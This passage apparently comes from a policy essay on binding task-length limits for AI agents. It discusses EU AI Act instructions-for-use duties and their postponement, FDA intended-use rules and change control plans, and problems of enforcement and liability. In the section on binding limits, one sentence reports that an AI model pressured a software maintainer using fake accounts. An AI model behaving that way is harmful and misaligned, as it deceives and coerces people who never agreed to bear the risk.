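A pilot must by law comply with the limitations in the flight manual. The EU AI Act imposes a similar duty on organizations that use systems it classes as high-risk, such as those for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that state the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy and the known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. Article 26 requires the deployer, meaning the organization that uses the system, to follow those instructions and to assign competent people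 to oversee it. An envelope statement would fit into these instructions, although Article 13 doesn't mention task length.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending regulation that took effect on July 27 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into products, according to Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry. The EU delayed them partly to give companies access to the technical standards and guidelines before the requirements begin, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

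US law regulates medical devices according to their intended use, which the manufacturer states. For most devices that carry real risk, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the evidence for that use before sale. Promoting the device for a substantially different purpose generally requires another review. Doctors, however, may use a legally sold device in ways the manufacturer never proposed, so the limit restricts the seller much more than the user.

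Since December 2022, the same law has expressly allowed a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make and how it will test them and assess their risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A developer of language models could similarly agree with a regulator or a large customer on the test tasks and the pass mark for every future version, and then release new versions without negotiating each one.

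General-purpose models mostly fall outside both regimes, because both depend on a particular purpose. A model that people use for programming and office work isn't a high-risk system under the AI Act. If a company builds a hiring tool on that model, the company becomes the provider and has to state the tool's accuracy, whether or not the model's developer has published anything to help. A chatbot generally isn't a medical device if its maker doesn't offer it for diagnosis or treatment, even when thousands of people ask it about their symptoms.

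### Whether limits should be binding

The best argument for binding limits is that the person who delegates a task often isn't the one harmed if it fails. The harm may fall on the employer, as in the model by Huang and colleagues, or on someone who never agreed to the risk, like the software maintainer whom Claude Mythos 5 pressured with fake accounts. Advice in a system card won't change the behavior of a user who gains from ignoring it. The agent is no safeguard either if it is as overconfident as the models Kaddour and colleagues tested.

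But a legal limit on task length would be hard to enforce. If experienced developers can't reliably say which of two tickets will take longer, an inspector could hardly prove that a task was a 40-minute job rather than a 30-minute one. The limit would also go out of date. If time horizons keep doubling every 110 days, they will grow about tenfold before the first of the EU's postponed duties applies. And a single limit would suit few users, because the right one depends on the stakes and on whether anyone checks the work.

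Liability could distort the published limits. If a developer were responsible for failures inside its stated limit and users for those outside it, the developer would be safest stating a very short limit, such as one minute. Competition might lead developers to state longer limits, since customers would prefer them, but only if customers could compare limits measured on the same tasks.

These objections apply much less to rules about what people can observe. A regulator can check whether an agent had to get approval before making a payment, whether a hospital used a model for a purpose its instructions excluded, and whether a developer retested its model after an update. A binding length limit makes most sense where the same task recurs and its length is already known, as when an insurer has an agent process one type of claim thousands of times a month. The insurer can test the agent on past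 claims, set the limit from the results, and have its software reject any claim longer or more complicated than the ones in the test.
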